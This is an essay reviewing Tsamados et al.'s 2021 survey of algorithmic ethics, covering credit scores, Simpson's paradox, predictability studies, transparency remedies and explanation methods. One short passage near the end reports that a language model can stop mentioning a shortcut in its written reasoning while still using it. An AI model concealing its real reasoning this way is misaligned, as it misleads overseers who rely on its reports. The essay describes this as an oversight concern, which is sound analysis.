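# Epistemic concerns in "The ethics of algorithms: key problems and solutions" (Tsamados et al., 2021)

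## The 2021 review and the map it updates

The ethics of algorithms deals with the moral questions that arise when people use computer procedures to sort, score, rank or recommend, and then act on the results. Banks use such procedures when deciding on loans, hospitals when allocating care, and courts when estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Some of the questions are about the decision itself, such as whether it treats people fairly. Others are epistemic, meaning they are about knowledge, and arise before the decision, such as whether the algorithm's output is good enough evidence to act on.

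*The ethics of algorithms: key problems and solutions* (Tsamados et al., 2021) reviews the academic literature on both sorts of question. All seven authors worked at the Oxford Internet Institute, and three of them also worked at the Alan Turing Institute. The review appeared as a preprint in July 2020 and online in the journal *AI & Society* in February 2021. It updates *The ethics of algorithms: Mapping the debate* (Mittelstadt et al., 2016), which sorted the debate into six ethical concerns and presented them as a conceptual map. Both papers came from the Digital Ethics Lab and share two authors, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, so the review is partly the team's assessment of its own earlier work.

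Tsamados et al. updated the 2016 map so soon because the field was moving quickly. Since 2016, governments, non-governmental organisations and companies had become prominent in the discussion of "fair" and "ethical" AI, and the research had grown enormously. They also wanted to add works that the 2016 paper had missed and cover new topics, such as the use of AI for social good. They kept the map itself unchanged because they thought it was still a fruitful way to organise the debate.

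### The chain from data to action

The map is based on a simple description of how people use algorithms to make decisions. The algorithm turns data into evidence for a conclusion. "Evidence" here means the algorithm's output, such as a score, label or ranking, not the raw data. The conclusion triggers or motivates an action, which may help or harm someone. Because software does part of this work somewhat independently of the people who build and run it, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result.

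Suppose a bank trains a model on its past loans. A woman applies for a loan, and the model puts her chance of default at 30 per cent. The bank refuses everyone above 20 per cent, so it sends her a letter of refusal.

The 30 per cent figure is inconclusive evidence. A model of this kind finds correlations in the records of earlier borrowers and reports a probability, but it does not establish what makes people default. Even if the figure is exactly right, about seven in ten applicants with records like hers would repay, and she may be one of them. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI*, a web page that reproduces and adapts the map, describes the difficulty as acting on an individual using knowledge about a population. The map links inconclusive evidence to the danger of unjustified action.

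Her score is also inscrutable evidence if nobody can follow the path from her data to the number. The loan officer may see only the number, the firm that sold the model may keep its workings secret, or the model may combine so many features that its own engineers cannot tell which of them counted against her. When data serve as evidence for a conclusion, people expect to be able to understand and examine the connection. When they cannot, the result is opacity. A score may be right or wrong whether or not anyone can explain it.

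Evidence is misguided when the data, the design or the setting of use makes it unreliable or skewed. The Council of Europe page cites the rule "garbage in, garbage out", which means that conclusions can be only as reliable and neutral as the data behind them. If the bank's records cover only people whom earlier loan officers approved, the model has learned little about the kind of applicant they rejected. It might put the woman's chance of default at 30 per cent when the true chance is 10 per cent. Inconclusive evidence has a different fault, because an estimate of 30 per cent can be correct as a probability and still leave open whether she will default. Tsamados and colleagues link misguided evidence to unwanted bias, using "bias" to mean any deviation from a standard, whether or not it is morally wrong.

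The other three concerns are unfair outcomes, transformative effects and traceability. Unfair outcomes are actions that discriminate, as when the bank's refusals fall mostly on one ethnic group. Transformative effects are changes in how people understand and organise their world, with a possible loss of autonomy and privacy. For example, applicants may begin to arrange their spending to improve their score in a system they have never seen. Traceability is the difficulty of finding the cause of a harm and the person responsible for it, as when the officer blames the score, the bank blames the vendor, and the vendor blames the data. In this scheme, unfair outcomes and transformative effects are normative concerns because they are about the action and its consequences, while traceability is both epistemic and normative.

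Tsamados and colleagues call the outputs of machine learning "non-deterministic" because the system induces them from data. The term could mislead, because a typical credit model, once trained, returns the same score for the same applicant every time. Inducing the score from data does mean that it is not guaranteed to be right.

### How the authors searched

Tsamados et al. searched Scopus, Web of Science, Google Scholar and the philosophy index PhilPapers for publications from November 2016 to March 2020. They combined terms for an algorithm ("algorithm", "machine learning", "software", "computer program") with terms for an ethical matter. Google Scholar returned about 93,000 results, of which they looked at the first 100. In all they counted 4,891 unique papers. They chose 180 of these for full reading based on titles and abstracts, then excluded 62 as off-topic, leaving 118. They added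 37 articles and books, nearly a quarter of the final 155 works, some from the bibliographies of the 118 and some because they agreed that a work would help.

The counts are hard to reconcile. A single query, for papers on algorithms and discrimination in Web of Science, returned 4,730 records, which would leave only 161 new papers from the other fifteen queries combined. Presumably the authors applied their limits on date, language or type of publication between the two counts, but they do not say when.

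The choice of search terms is a more serious issue for the epistemic concerns. Besides "ethics", the authors searched for traceability, fairness, autonomy, accountability or responsibility, transparency or scrutability or opacity, and discrimination. These terms cover inscrutable evidence well, but none is specific to inconclusive evidence (such as "uncertainty" or "causation") or misguided evidence (such as "bias" or "data quality"). Papers on these two concerns could enter the review only if they also used one of the listed terms. The list also weakens the authors' conclusion that the six categories "have withstood the test of time", because a search using words taken largely from a map will mostly find papers that fit it.

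The search covered only English-language articles in peer-reviewed journals and conference proceedings. That excludes most of what governments, campaigners and journalists publish, although their arrival in the debate was one of the reasons for the update. The review still discusses some of this work, including a 2016 article, neither peer-reviewed nor within the search dates, in which the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The authors also note that many of the 4,891 papers were purely technical, especially those on transparency and discrimination. In these papers, computer scientists propose and test methods for explaining a model or correcting its bias. Because the review sets most of them aside, it will be better on why opacity matters than on how far anyone can reduce it.

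The 2021 review is a good guide to what scholars were discussing in the years it covers and to the remedies they were proposing. But it does not grade the studies by quality or pool their results, so a remedy that ten papers recommend and nobody has tried would look much the same in it as one that works. Trials, audits and field studies are needed to find out whether a remedy works.

### Where evidence ends and ethics begins

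Mittelstadt and colleagues argued for keeping normative concerns apart from epistemic ones because an action can be discriminatory solely through its effect on a protected class of people, even if the evidence for it is conclusive, scrutable and well founded. For example, suppose a bank's model gets every probability right, uses sound data and is fully open to inspection. If a history of poverty has made default more common in one ethnic group, the bank will still refuse that group more often, and one can still object to this.

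That argument seems right, and it shows that good evidence does not guarantee a fair action, but it does not show that one can judge the evidence without any ethics. This is where the line becomes problematic.

The review treats opacity as both an epistemic and a normative concern. The map places it under inscrutable evidence, which is epistemic, but Tsamados and colleagues also list "lack of transparency (opacity)" among the normative concerns, next to unfair outcomes and unintended consequences. This may be a slip. A more charitable reading is that inscrutability is the defect in the evidence and opacity is the wrong that follows from it. For example, an applicant refused without explanation has a complaint even if the model was right about her. But on that reading, the unjustified actions that follow from inconclusive evidence should also count as normative, and the line between the map's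 epistemic and normative halves becomes less clear.

The bank's cut-off raises the same difficulty. The data alone do not determine whether the bank should refuse at 20 per cent or at 40. That choice requires a value judgement about how bad it is to turn away someone who would have repaid, compared with lending to someone who will not. Whether the evidence is good enough therefore depends partly on what is at stake for the people concerned.

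Pozzi and Durán (2024), in *From ethics to epistemology and back again*, use the 2016 paper as their main example of what they call the "informativeness account", and say that the 2021 review kept its method unchanged. On this account, facts about the quality of evidence inform ethical judgements, but ethical facts never change the assessment of the evidence. Pozzi and Durán object to treating the epistemic assessment as independent of ethics, not to using epistemic faults to find ethical problems.

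Pozzi and Durán imagine a medical system that correctly diagnoses a patient's melanoma, recommends chemotherapy and gives a good explanation. Chemotherapy often causes anaemia, which doctors may treat with a blood transfusion, but this patient's values rule out transfusions. They say the doctor is still justified in going ahead under the informativeness account, because it gives the patient's values no role in assessing the recommendation. Simply ignoring the system is not a solution, since the doctor may have no other treatment worked out and an untreated melanoma also harms the patient. Pozzi and Durán want the patient's values to go back into the system so that it can produce a new recommendation, perhaps surgery. They think leaving those values out also wrongs the patient, by treating a person who could inform the decision as a mere source of data.

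How much this proves is open to doubt, because the case stipulates that the doctor cannot dispute or refuse the system's advice. Pozzi and Durán defend the stipulation by pointing to American software that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse, which doctors are expected to act on without knowing how it produces a score. They also grant that the doctor is right to believe chemotherapy is biologically the best treatment. A defender of the map could reply that the system answered a narrower question than the doctor needed to ask, so its output is misguided evidence, a category the map already has. The review gives a similar example of clinical algorithms that use vital signs but not a patient's will to live. But seeing that the question was too narrow requires knowing what the patient cares about, so a defender who says this concedes that an ethical fact helped settle whether the evidence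 was good.

Other philosophers have questioned how epistemic and ethical concerns relate, without addressing the map in particular. In *Connecting ethics and epistemology of AI*, Russo, Schliesser and Wagemans (2022) criticize the two fields for being largely disconnected and propose taking values into account from the start when making a system inspectable. Babushkina's position is closer to that of Mittelstadt and colleagues. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, she credits them with tracing ethical problems to epistemic ones, and wants to go further by deriving the moral rules for using a system from an account of what its outputs entitle anyone to believe. Her example is a person who must decide whether to adopt an unseen animal based on a program that tells dogs from wolves. The program has a high reported success rate, but it identifies wolves by the snow in the background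 of the photograph. To decide responsibly whether to take the animal home, the person must first ask how far the output can be trusted. Her argument supports the map's placing of epistemic questions before ethical ones more than its separation of the two.

"Epistemic" and "normative" are probably best treated as two questions about the same fact, because sorting each problem into only one of the two categories does not work well.

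### Later use of the map

The categories have still been convenient. *Mapping the public debate on ethical concerns* used them to classify a year of articles about algorithms in leading British newspapers, and argued that the press covered a limited range of concerns. Pozzi and Durán note that Jessica Morley, a co-author of the 2021 review, and others applied the method to AI in health care in 2020. The Council of Europe page keeps the three epistemic and two normative concerns, with traceability as an overarching concern, and adds entries on safety, auditing and automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's output over one's own judgement. It treats automation bias as a problem of responsibility, whereas Tsamados and colleagues discuss it under inconclusive evidence, so people can evidently agree on the six concerns and still disagree about where a problem belongs.

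Tsamados et al. named one gap in the map, the growing interest in using algorithms for social good, but did not add a seventh concern to cover it. The map then became a chapter of Floridi's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), with the same six headings in the same order. The field around it has since widened. In 2016 Floridi and Taddeo divided digital ethics into the ethics of data, algorithms and practices; a chapter in *A companion to digital ethics* (2025), which Floridi edited, adds hardware and infrastructures.

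## Acting on uncertain correlations

A credit score is inconclusive evidence because it is only a probability and rests on correlations, not causes. Tsamados and colleagues argue that acting on such evidence may also be unjustified because large datasets contain many meaningless associations, and people tend to believe the result anyway because a computer produced it.

### A fixed score and an uncertain outcome

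Since a trained credit model gives identical applicants identical scores, the bank's uncertainty must come from somewhere else. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical paper on what test scores can establish, treat a model as a fixed function *f* that takes a person's recorded features and returns a prediction. Its expected error is

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

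where X stands for the features of a randomly drawn person, Y for what actually happens to that person, and ℓ for the chosen measure of error. The chance in this formula is all in X and Y. Of two applicants with the same record, one may repay and the other default, because of what the records leave out and because of luck in people's lives.

The objection to acting on an individual using knowledge about a population seems right in a weaker form, in which a probability can justify an action only when considered together with the consequences of being wrong. Taken strictly, the objection would rule out far too much, because doctors, insurers and loan officers without computers also judge people by what happened to others like them.

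Suppose the bank earns G on a repaid loan and loses L on a default. If the chance of default is p, lending pays on average when (1 − p)G is greater than pL, so the bank should refuse applicants whose p is above G/(G + L). A cut-off of 20 per cent therefore suits a bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. This calculation omits the harm to applicants who are wrongly refused. If the bank gave that harm any weight, its cut-off would probably be higher.

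### Patterns that arise by chance

Tsamados and colleagues use the term "apophenia" for the danger of meaningless associations. They take it from danah boyd and Kate Crawford (2012), who described it as "seeing patterns where none actually exist". This happens easily when a dataset has many variables. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020) used a survey with 12,942 variables about each family. If a researcher tested every variable against an outcome unrelated to any of them, and counted a correlation as significant if chance alone would produce one that strong less than 5 per cent of the time, about 650 variables would pass.

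Tsamados and colleagues also warn that more data may make this worse. Whether it does depends on whether the data adds variables or people. With more variables, more correlations are likely to arise by chance. These chance correlations shrink as people are added, roughly with the square root of the sample size, so a hundred times as many families would make them about ten times weaker.

### Accurate figures and the wrong operation

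Some real correlations still mislead. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986) compared treatments for kidney stones in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*. They counted a treatment as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. Open surgery succeeded in 78 per cent of patients and percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation, in 83 per cent. The keyhole operation also cost the health service about half as much, so a hospital with only these figures would choose it.

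*Confounding*, a post on the website of the computer scientist Léon Bottou, gives the results for the same patients by size of stone:

| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Keyhole operation | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery had better results than keyhole surgery for both small and large stones, but worse results overall. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happened because doctors used open surgery mainly for large stones, which are harder to treat by either method. Three quarters of the open surgery patients had large stones, compared with under a quarter of the keyhole patients.

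One way to correct for this is to estimate how often each treatment would have succeeded if all 700 patients had received it. Of these patients, 357 had small stones and 343 had large ones. Applying the success rates in the table to those numbers gives about 83 per cent for open surgery and 78 per cent for the keyhole operation, which reverses the original result.

The correction is valid only if stone size influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome, and nothing else influenced both. This is a causal assumption that is not in the table. The post on Bottou's website includes a possible exception, the availability of an experienced surgeon, which could affect both which operation a patient gets and how well it goes. Taking this into account might reverse the answer again. If nobody had recorded who the surgeon was, counting more patients would not help, but assigning treatments at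 random would, because the choice of operation would then not depend on the surgeon or on anything else about the case.

Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, explains that the same data can justify opposite decisions. Suppose the two middle columns of the table were for patients with low and high blood pressure after treatment, and that the treatment works partly by changing blood pressure. Splitting the patients by blood pressure would then hide part of the treatment's effect, so the hospital should use the overall rates. Both causal stories can produce the same data, so no statistical test can tell them apart. Under Pearl's rule, the analyst should split the data by a single variable if the treatment does not affect that variable and if splitting blocks every non-causal route linking treatment and outcome. To apply the rule, the analyst has to draw a diagram of what causes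 what, using knowledge from outside the dataset.

None of this matters if the aim is only to predict. As long as doctors keep choosing operations as before, 83 per cent is a good estimate of the chance of success for a patient having keyhole surgery whose stone size is unknown. The figure becomes misleading when the hospital uses it to change who gets which operation.

Tsamados and colleagues treat Simpson's paradox differently, using it as an example of a data-quality problem. They say that a pattern may come from the system that the data describe, from the dataset, or from skilful manipulation of the dataset, and they blame poor data quality in the last two cases. But the kidney-stone reversal came from how doctors chose treatments, and did not need a wrong entry or any manipulation. A defender could fairly reply that completeness is part of data quality, and that records without stone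 size are incomplete. However, the records presumably lack the patients' shoe sizes too, and knowing which omission matters requires a view about causes.

Pearl's causal diagnosis has critics. Spanos, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), sees the paradox as a sign that the analyst has chosen the wrong statistical model. Dong, Cai and Zhao, in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding*, argue that confounding, such as the distortion stone size caused here, cannot explain every case. Neither objection implies that bad records cause the paradox. The paradox may also be fairly uncommon. The encyclopedia cites simulations that put the probability of a full reversal at 3 per cent or less, though real datasets, which analysts can split in many ways, may differ.

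### Whether more data would help

Tsamados and colleagues write that "more data by themselves do not lead to greater accuracy." They support this mainly with work on racial profiling, where the data reflect old inequalities. Studies of how well anyone can predict people's lives test the claim more directly.

Salganik and colleagues organised the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict the same six outcomes from the same data. The data covered 4,242 families with a child born in a large American city around 2000. Teams received information from the child's birth to age nine, plus the age-15 outcomes for half of the families, and predicted those of the rest. The outcomes were the child's school grades and grit, the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training.

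The organisers scored predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for every family. The best entries reached about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression with four variables chosen by an expert did nearly as well. The errors depended much more on the family than on the method, so the teams mostly failed on the same families.

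Predictions were also poor when Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…*, extended the test from six outcomes to 484 in the same survey, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of outcomes the selected model did no better than predicting the average. The median gain over a regression with a single variable was 0.01. Teenagers' height was one of the most predictable outcomes, with an R² of 0.62, but their sex and height at age nine alone predicted it just as well.

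Both studies had few families and many variables, so they cannot show how a much larger sample would affect prediction. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, describe a contest in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some models were trained on official register data for about 4 million people, and others on survey data with known outcomes for only 987 people.

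The contest used the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted. The best register model scored 0.59. Of the people it predicted would have a child, 55 per cent did, so an official who acted on those predictions would be wrong nearly half the time. The best survey model scored 0.76. Part of that lead arose because births were more common in the survey group, which raises F1. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the survey model scored 0.63, and its margin of error included the register model's score. The safest conclusion is that the register model, despite having millions more records, did not outperform the model based on a small survey.

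Unlike the registers, the survey asked people whether and when they planned to have a child. Predictions based on those answers alone had an F1 of 0.64. Training on more people improved the register model up to a point. Its score fell to 0.50 when the researchers cut its training data to the size of the survey, but the gains beyond about 100,000 people were marginal.

Chance explains only part of the gap between an F1 of 0.59 and a perfect score. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which age, partnership and intentions were fully known, and only conception, pregnancy loss and failed contraception were left to chance. Even then, the best achievable F1 for the register data was between 0.88 and 0.96, depending on how many births come from failed contraception.

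Low scores do not prove that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, that conclusion would require models and data good enough to approach the best possible prediction, with missing or badly measured information ruled out. The Fragile Families Challenge had three times as many variables as families, which is a poor basis for finding the limit of prediction. Interviews with 40 of the families later turned up influences that the survey had missed, such as one child's strong support from people outside the immediate family. Some outcomes are also easier to predict. A study of Americans in their forties reached an R² of 0.53 for hourly wages (on a logarithmic scale). Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude more narrowly that prediction from the data typically available is very likely to be poor, especially for young and marginalised people. The Dutch study weakens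 the objection about sample size, at least for predicting births, but not the one about missing information, because it excluded medical records and had no genetic data.

Language models are a counterexample to any general rule that more data do not improve accuracy. They became much better at predicting text as developers made them larger and trained them on more of it. A likely reason for the difference is that a passage of text contains much of the information needed to guess its next word, whereas a tax record contains little about whether a couple wants a baby. One team in the Dutch contest fine-tuned a large language model on life histories written out as text. It scored 0.57, slightly below the winning model, a conventional ensemble of decision trees. The words "by themselves" in the review's sentence are therefore important, because more data help when they contain information about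 the outcome that the model does not already have.

### Trusting the computer too much, or too little

Uncertain scores do more harm when people treat them as certain, and Tsamados and colleagues fear that people do so because computer output seems mechanical and therefore objective. Decision-makers may then ignore their own experience (automation bias) or use the score to avoid responsibility for the decision. According to the paper, this is likely to be worse when nobody understands how the system reached its output.

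Field evidence suggests that people do not always defer to algorithmic recommendations. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji et al., 2025) describes a large pilot study, published in 2009, that randomised which employment caseworkers could use a program recommending the best scheme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations. The study shows that an organisation can also fail in the opposite way to overreliance, by buying a system that its staff disregard. It did not directly test automation bias, which would require giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it.

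Too many alarms can have the same effect. Epic, an American health-technology company, sold hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside evaluation found that the model raised alerts for 18 per cent of hospitalised patients but still missed 67 per cent of those with sepsis. Liu and colleagues point out that so many alerts tire the staff who must respond to them.

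### What the remedies can fix

Tsamados and colleagues recommend independently validating and retaining data, making results reproducible, and auditing systems for unfair or unintended effects. These measures address some of the faults better than others.

Reproducibility is a good defence against apophenia if it means testing a pattern on new cases, because repeating an analysis on the same data would reproduce a chance pattern. In a strict example of such testing, Cantrell and colleagues developed their method on half of the families and are keeping the other half untouched for a single final run.

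The model needs to be tested as well as the data, in the place where people will use it. Epic claimed that its sepsis model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The outside evaluation, published in 2021, found an AUC of 0.63, and Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version. This was a success for independent validation, but it came years after hospitals had begun using the model.

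None of these checks would solve the kidney-stone problem. A hospital might still choose the wrong operation even if the records passed validation and another team reproduced the percentages. It would need a randomised trial or a defensible causal argument, and the review's list of remedies for inconclusive evidence includes neither.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) are much more critical in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They use "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base decisions about that person on the prediction. They collected 47 examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, then examined eight influential ones, including the COMPAS risk tool, a hiring platform and a lender. They found seven recurring flaws that, in their view, engineering changes cannot easily fix. One is that social outcomes are only partly predictable.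 Another is that the decision can change the outcome. For example, setting a higher bail amount because of a predicted risk of reoffending can make reoffending more likely. A third is that giving people an adequate way to contest decisions uses up the savings that justified the system.

They object that these systems fail by their sellers' own standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. They conclude that any such system is illegitimate by default until its developer shows how it avoids the flaws. They chose the eight cases for their impact, and some of the evidence is circumstantial, so the study cannot show how common the flaws are among such systems. The evidence supports putting the burden of proof on developers better than it supports abandoning prediction.

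All four authors also contributed to the closest thing to a reply, the paper by Liu and colleagues. It argues that a prediction system should be judged as an intervention, by whether it leaves people better off than the realistic alternative would. That alternative is often an official's discretion or a crude priority list, which also have faults. The results so far are mixed. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme that used student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout suggested weak effects or none.

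The Georgia State result is for the whole programme, so the advisers may have contributed more to it than the predictions did. Even so, it suggests that treating action on uncertain correlations as illegitimate by default is too strict for systems that offer help. A wrongly flagged student has an unnecessary meeting with an adviser, which is less harmful than the jail time a wrongly flagged defendant may face.

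## Opaque systems and how to explain them

A student or defendant who wants to challenge an algorithm's mistaken flag has to find out how the algorithm produced it, but often nobody can explain this. Tsamados and colleagues list several causes of this opacity, which need different remedies.

Secrecy is in principle the simplest cause of opacity to deal with, because a court or regulator could order a firm to disclose data it has obscured or a model it has hidden. Money and effort can reduce the problems caused by badly structured code and data, and by a lack of tools for viewing large amounts of either. Size is harder to deal with, because a model may combine so many numbers that no person could follow the calculation, even with full access and good tools.

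Training makes a model harder to explain because its rules change as it learns, and its developers lose track of why. Tsamados and colleagues reply that the outcomes need not be opaque, since developers can adjust the training settings and see how the outputs change. But developers mostly learn from this how the training procedure behaves. The woman in the bank example still would not know why the model put her chance of default at 30 per cent.

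The size of a system is also partly its developers' choice. Tsamados et al. (2021) cite Martin's (2019) warning that the difficulty of explaining complex systems should not become an incentive to build them to avoid responsibility. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a regression with four variables did nearly as well as the best entries. Where a simple model does nearly as well, a bank could use one its staff can understand and lose little accuracy, but there is no comparably simple substitute for a large language model.

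The last cause of opacity is constant revision. Google, for example, can improve its search algorithm whenever it likes, but a website owner who has worked out why their site ranks badly may find that the explanation is already out of date. Keeping up would require constant monitoring, which is impossible for most people. A company can also use frequent changes to obscure what its system did in the past.

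### Transparency as a means

Tsamados and colleagues follow Floridi and Turilli (2009) in calling transparency a "pro-ethical condition" rather than an ethical principle. Transparency can help people contest a decision or hold someone responsible for it, but it can also hinder other aims. On this view, anyone demanding transparency should specify what people need to know and why.

Tsamados et al. give three reasons for limiting transparency. Too much information can overwhelm people, disclosure can help them game the system, and work on transparency can take resources from safety and accuracy. They add that gaming the system is easier for people with more digital skills, which creates a new inequality.

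The gaming argument depends on which inputs the model uses. If the bank reveals that debt counts against applicants, some will pay off debts, which presumably makes them more likely to repay a loan. Others will move their debts to a lender that does not report them, which improves their score without making them more likely to repay. Disclosure is therefore riskiest for inputs that applicants can change without affecting whether they repay.

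On information overload, Tsamados and colleagues cite *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016), an experiment with 103 people on an online course who had graded their own essays and had them graded by other learners. An algorithm adjusted the peer grades for bias and inaccuracy. Kizilcec randomly assigned each learner to one of three levels of transparency. The low group saw the final grade and a sentence attributing it to their peers. The medium group also read a short account of the adjustment. The high group saw all this plus the individual peer grades and how the algorithm had changed them. The learners then rated their understanding of the grading, its fairness and accuracy, and their trust in their peers. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

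| Transparency | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Low (39 learners) | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Medium (34 learners) | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| High (30 learners) | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners trusted the system less than the others, except in the medium group. This is weak evidence for a general rule, since the 103 participants were split across six cells and trust was self-reported. It is also unclear whether overload was the cause. Learners in the high group reported understanding the system less well than those in the medium group, which is consistent with overload, but Kizilcec suggests another explanation, that seeing the raw grades drew attention back to a disappointing result. If so, the extra information may have given people something to object to, which is one of the purposes of transparency.

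The experiment also did not vary the quality of the grading, so it cannot show whether the medium group's extra trust was deserved. A reassuring paragraph about adjusting for bias might raise trust in a bad algorithm just as much.

### Documents, assessments and audits

Tsamados and colleagues discuss datasheets as one remedy. Gebru and colleagues took the idea from the electronics industry, where each component comes with a document giving its test results and recommended uses. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators record why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and what it is suitable for. The bank would state in its datasheet that its records cover only applicants whom earlier loan officers approved, which a firm buying the data could not easily guess. When the review appeared, datasheets were uncommon and had no agreed format. They help with constant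 revision only if someone updates them at every change.

Diakopoulos and Koliska worked out a broader list of things to disclose, using focus groups with 50 people from the news media and universities. The Columbia Journalism Review describes its four layers. Applied to the bank, they would cover:

- **Data:** when and from whom the bank collected its loan records, and what is missing from them.
- **Model:** which inputs the model uses and how it combines them.
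- **Inference:** how uncertain the predictions are, for example how many applicants with a score of 30 per cent went on to default.
- **Interface:** how the loan officer and the applicant get to see any of this.

The inference layer would be most useful to the loan officer, who needs to know how far to rely on the number. The focus groups also doubted that organisations had much incentive to disclose anything, and raised the problem of information overload. The news site BuzzFeed dealt with this problem in its investigation "The Tennis Racket" by offering different levels of detail.

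In an impact assessment, an organisation considers the harms a system could cause, ideally before it starts using the system. The AI Now Institute, a research centre then at New York University, published guidance for these assessments in 2018, hoping to encourage more transparent design and give the public more control. An assessment may prevent an organisation from buying a bad system, but it will not explain why a particular request was refused.

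An auditor can test a system without seeing its inner workings, either by submitting pairs of loan applications that differ in one respect or by comparing past scores with what happened later. The outside evaluation of Epic's sepsis model needed only the model's scores and the patients' outcomes. Audits are therefore the best of these remedies against secrecy, provided that the auditor can get the outputs. However, it is easier to detect a problem through an audit than to find its cause.

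### What an explanation tool returns

Tsamados and colleagues also point to software that helps people interpret models, such as IBM's AI Explainability 360 and Google's What-If Tool. Two common kinds of output are the contribution of each input and the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Both are easiest to see with a model simple enough to write down. Suppose the bank used

chance of default (%) = 5 + 0.4 × debt + 6 × missed payments − 0.5 × years in job,

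where debt is a percentage of yearly income. The tool compares the woman with the average applicant:

| Input | Average applicant | The woman | Contribution to her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 20% | 35% | +6 points |
| Missed payments | 0.5 | 2 | +9 points |
| Years in job | 6 | 2 | +2 points |
| **Chance of default** | **13%** | **30%** | **+17 points** |

Her missed payments seem to be the main reason for the refusal, but this depends on the group she is compared with. Against a group averaging 10 per cent debt and one missed payment, her debt would contribute 10 points and her missed payments 6, even though the model and her record are the same.

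To get the loan, she must lower her score by 10 points, to the bank's cut-off of 20 per cent. She would have scored 18 per cent with no missed payments, but she cannot undo those. If she can change only her debt, it has to fall from 35 to 10 per cent of her income. Two more years in her job would take a point off her score, and reducing her debt to 12.5 per cent of her income would then be enough. Someone must therefore decide which inputs a person can change, and how to weigh a year in a job against a reduction in debt, before a tool can look for the "smallest" change.

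Tsamados and colleagues divide explanations into two types. For them, a subject-centric explanation is tailored in accuracy and length to the user and the user's interactions with the algorithm, while a model-centric one concerns the whole model and is the same for every audience. The legal scholars Edwards and Veale, whose 2017 work the review cites, define these types differently. They build a subject-centric explanation around one input record, real or invented. It might cover what changes would reverse the woman's refusal, which past borrowers were most like her, what sort of people got the same treatment, or how often the model is wrong about people like her. Their model-centric explanation covers things like the model's purpose, training data, accuracy and general logic.

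The two accounts differ on some cases. A technical analysis of the woman's refusal, written for the bank's engineers, is subject-centric for Edwards and Veale because it concerns her record. A simple leaflet about the whole model, written for applicants, is model-centric for them even though it is tailored to its readers. Their version is more useful for deciding what to request, because it separates what an explanation is about from whom it is for. A refused applicant may well need both types. She could not learn from the contributions in the table whether the bank had any good reason to count years in a job.

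### Whether explanations match the model

In the loan example, the explanation is exact because the effects of the inputs add up. In many models they don't. Suppose a model adds 12 points for having both high debt and a missed payment, and nothing for having only one of them. Shapley values, a widely used method, average each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added, and so give each of them 6 points. Clearing the debt would lower the score of an applicant with both by 12 points, but the applicant might conclude that it would lower it by only 6. The figure of 6 is a correct Shapley value, but the applicant needs to know the effect of clearing the debt while the missed payment remains.

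Language models can write out their reasoning, which looks like a more direct explanation. This reasoning can also be misleading, because a model that learns to stop mentioning a shortcut may keep using it. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would then think it had improved.

Looking inside the model avoids relying on what it writes, but its size is still a problem. Someone who knew what each neuron (a small unit of a neural network) does would still have to work out how a very large number of them produced one answer.

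### What companies disclose and what EU law requires

Disclosure by the companies that build the largest models has not improved steadily. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they reveal their data sources and computing power. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how their models are used and with what effects.

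Companies' behaviour changed less than the fall from 58 to about 41 suggests, because Wan and colleagues significantly revised the indicators in 2025 and scored some companies for the first time. They also gathered the information themselves for six companies, whereas every company scored in 2024 had submitted a report. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, one of the top three scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

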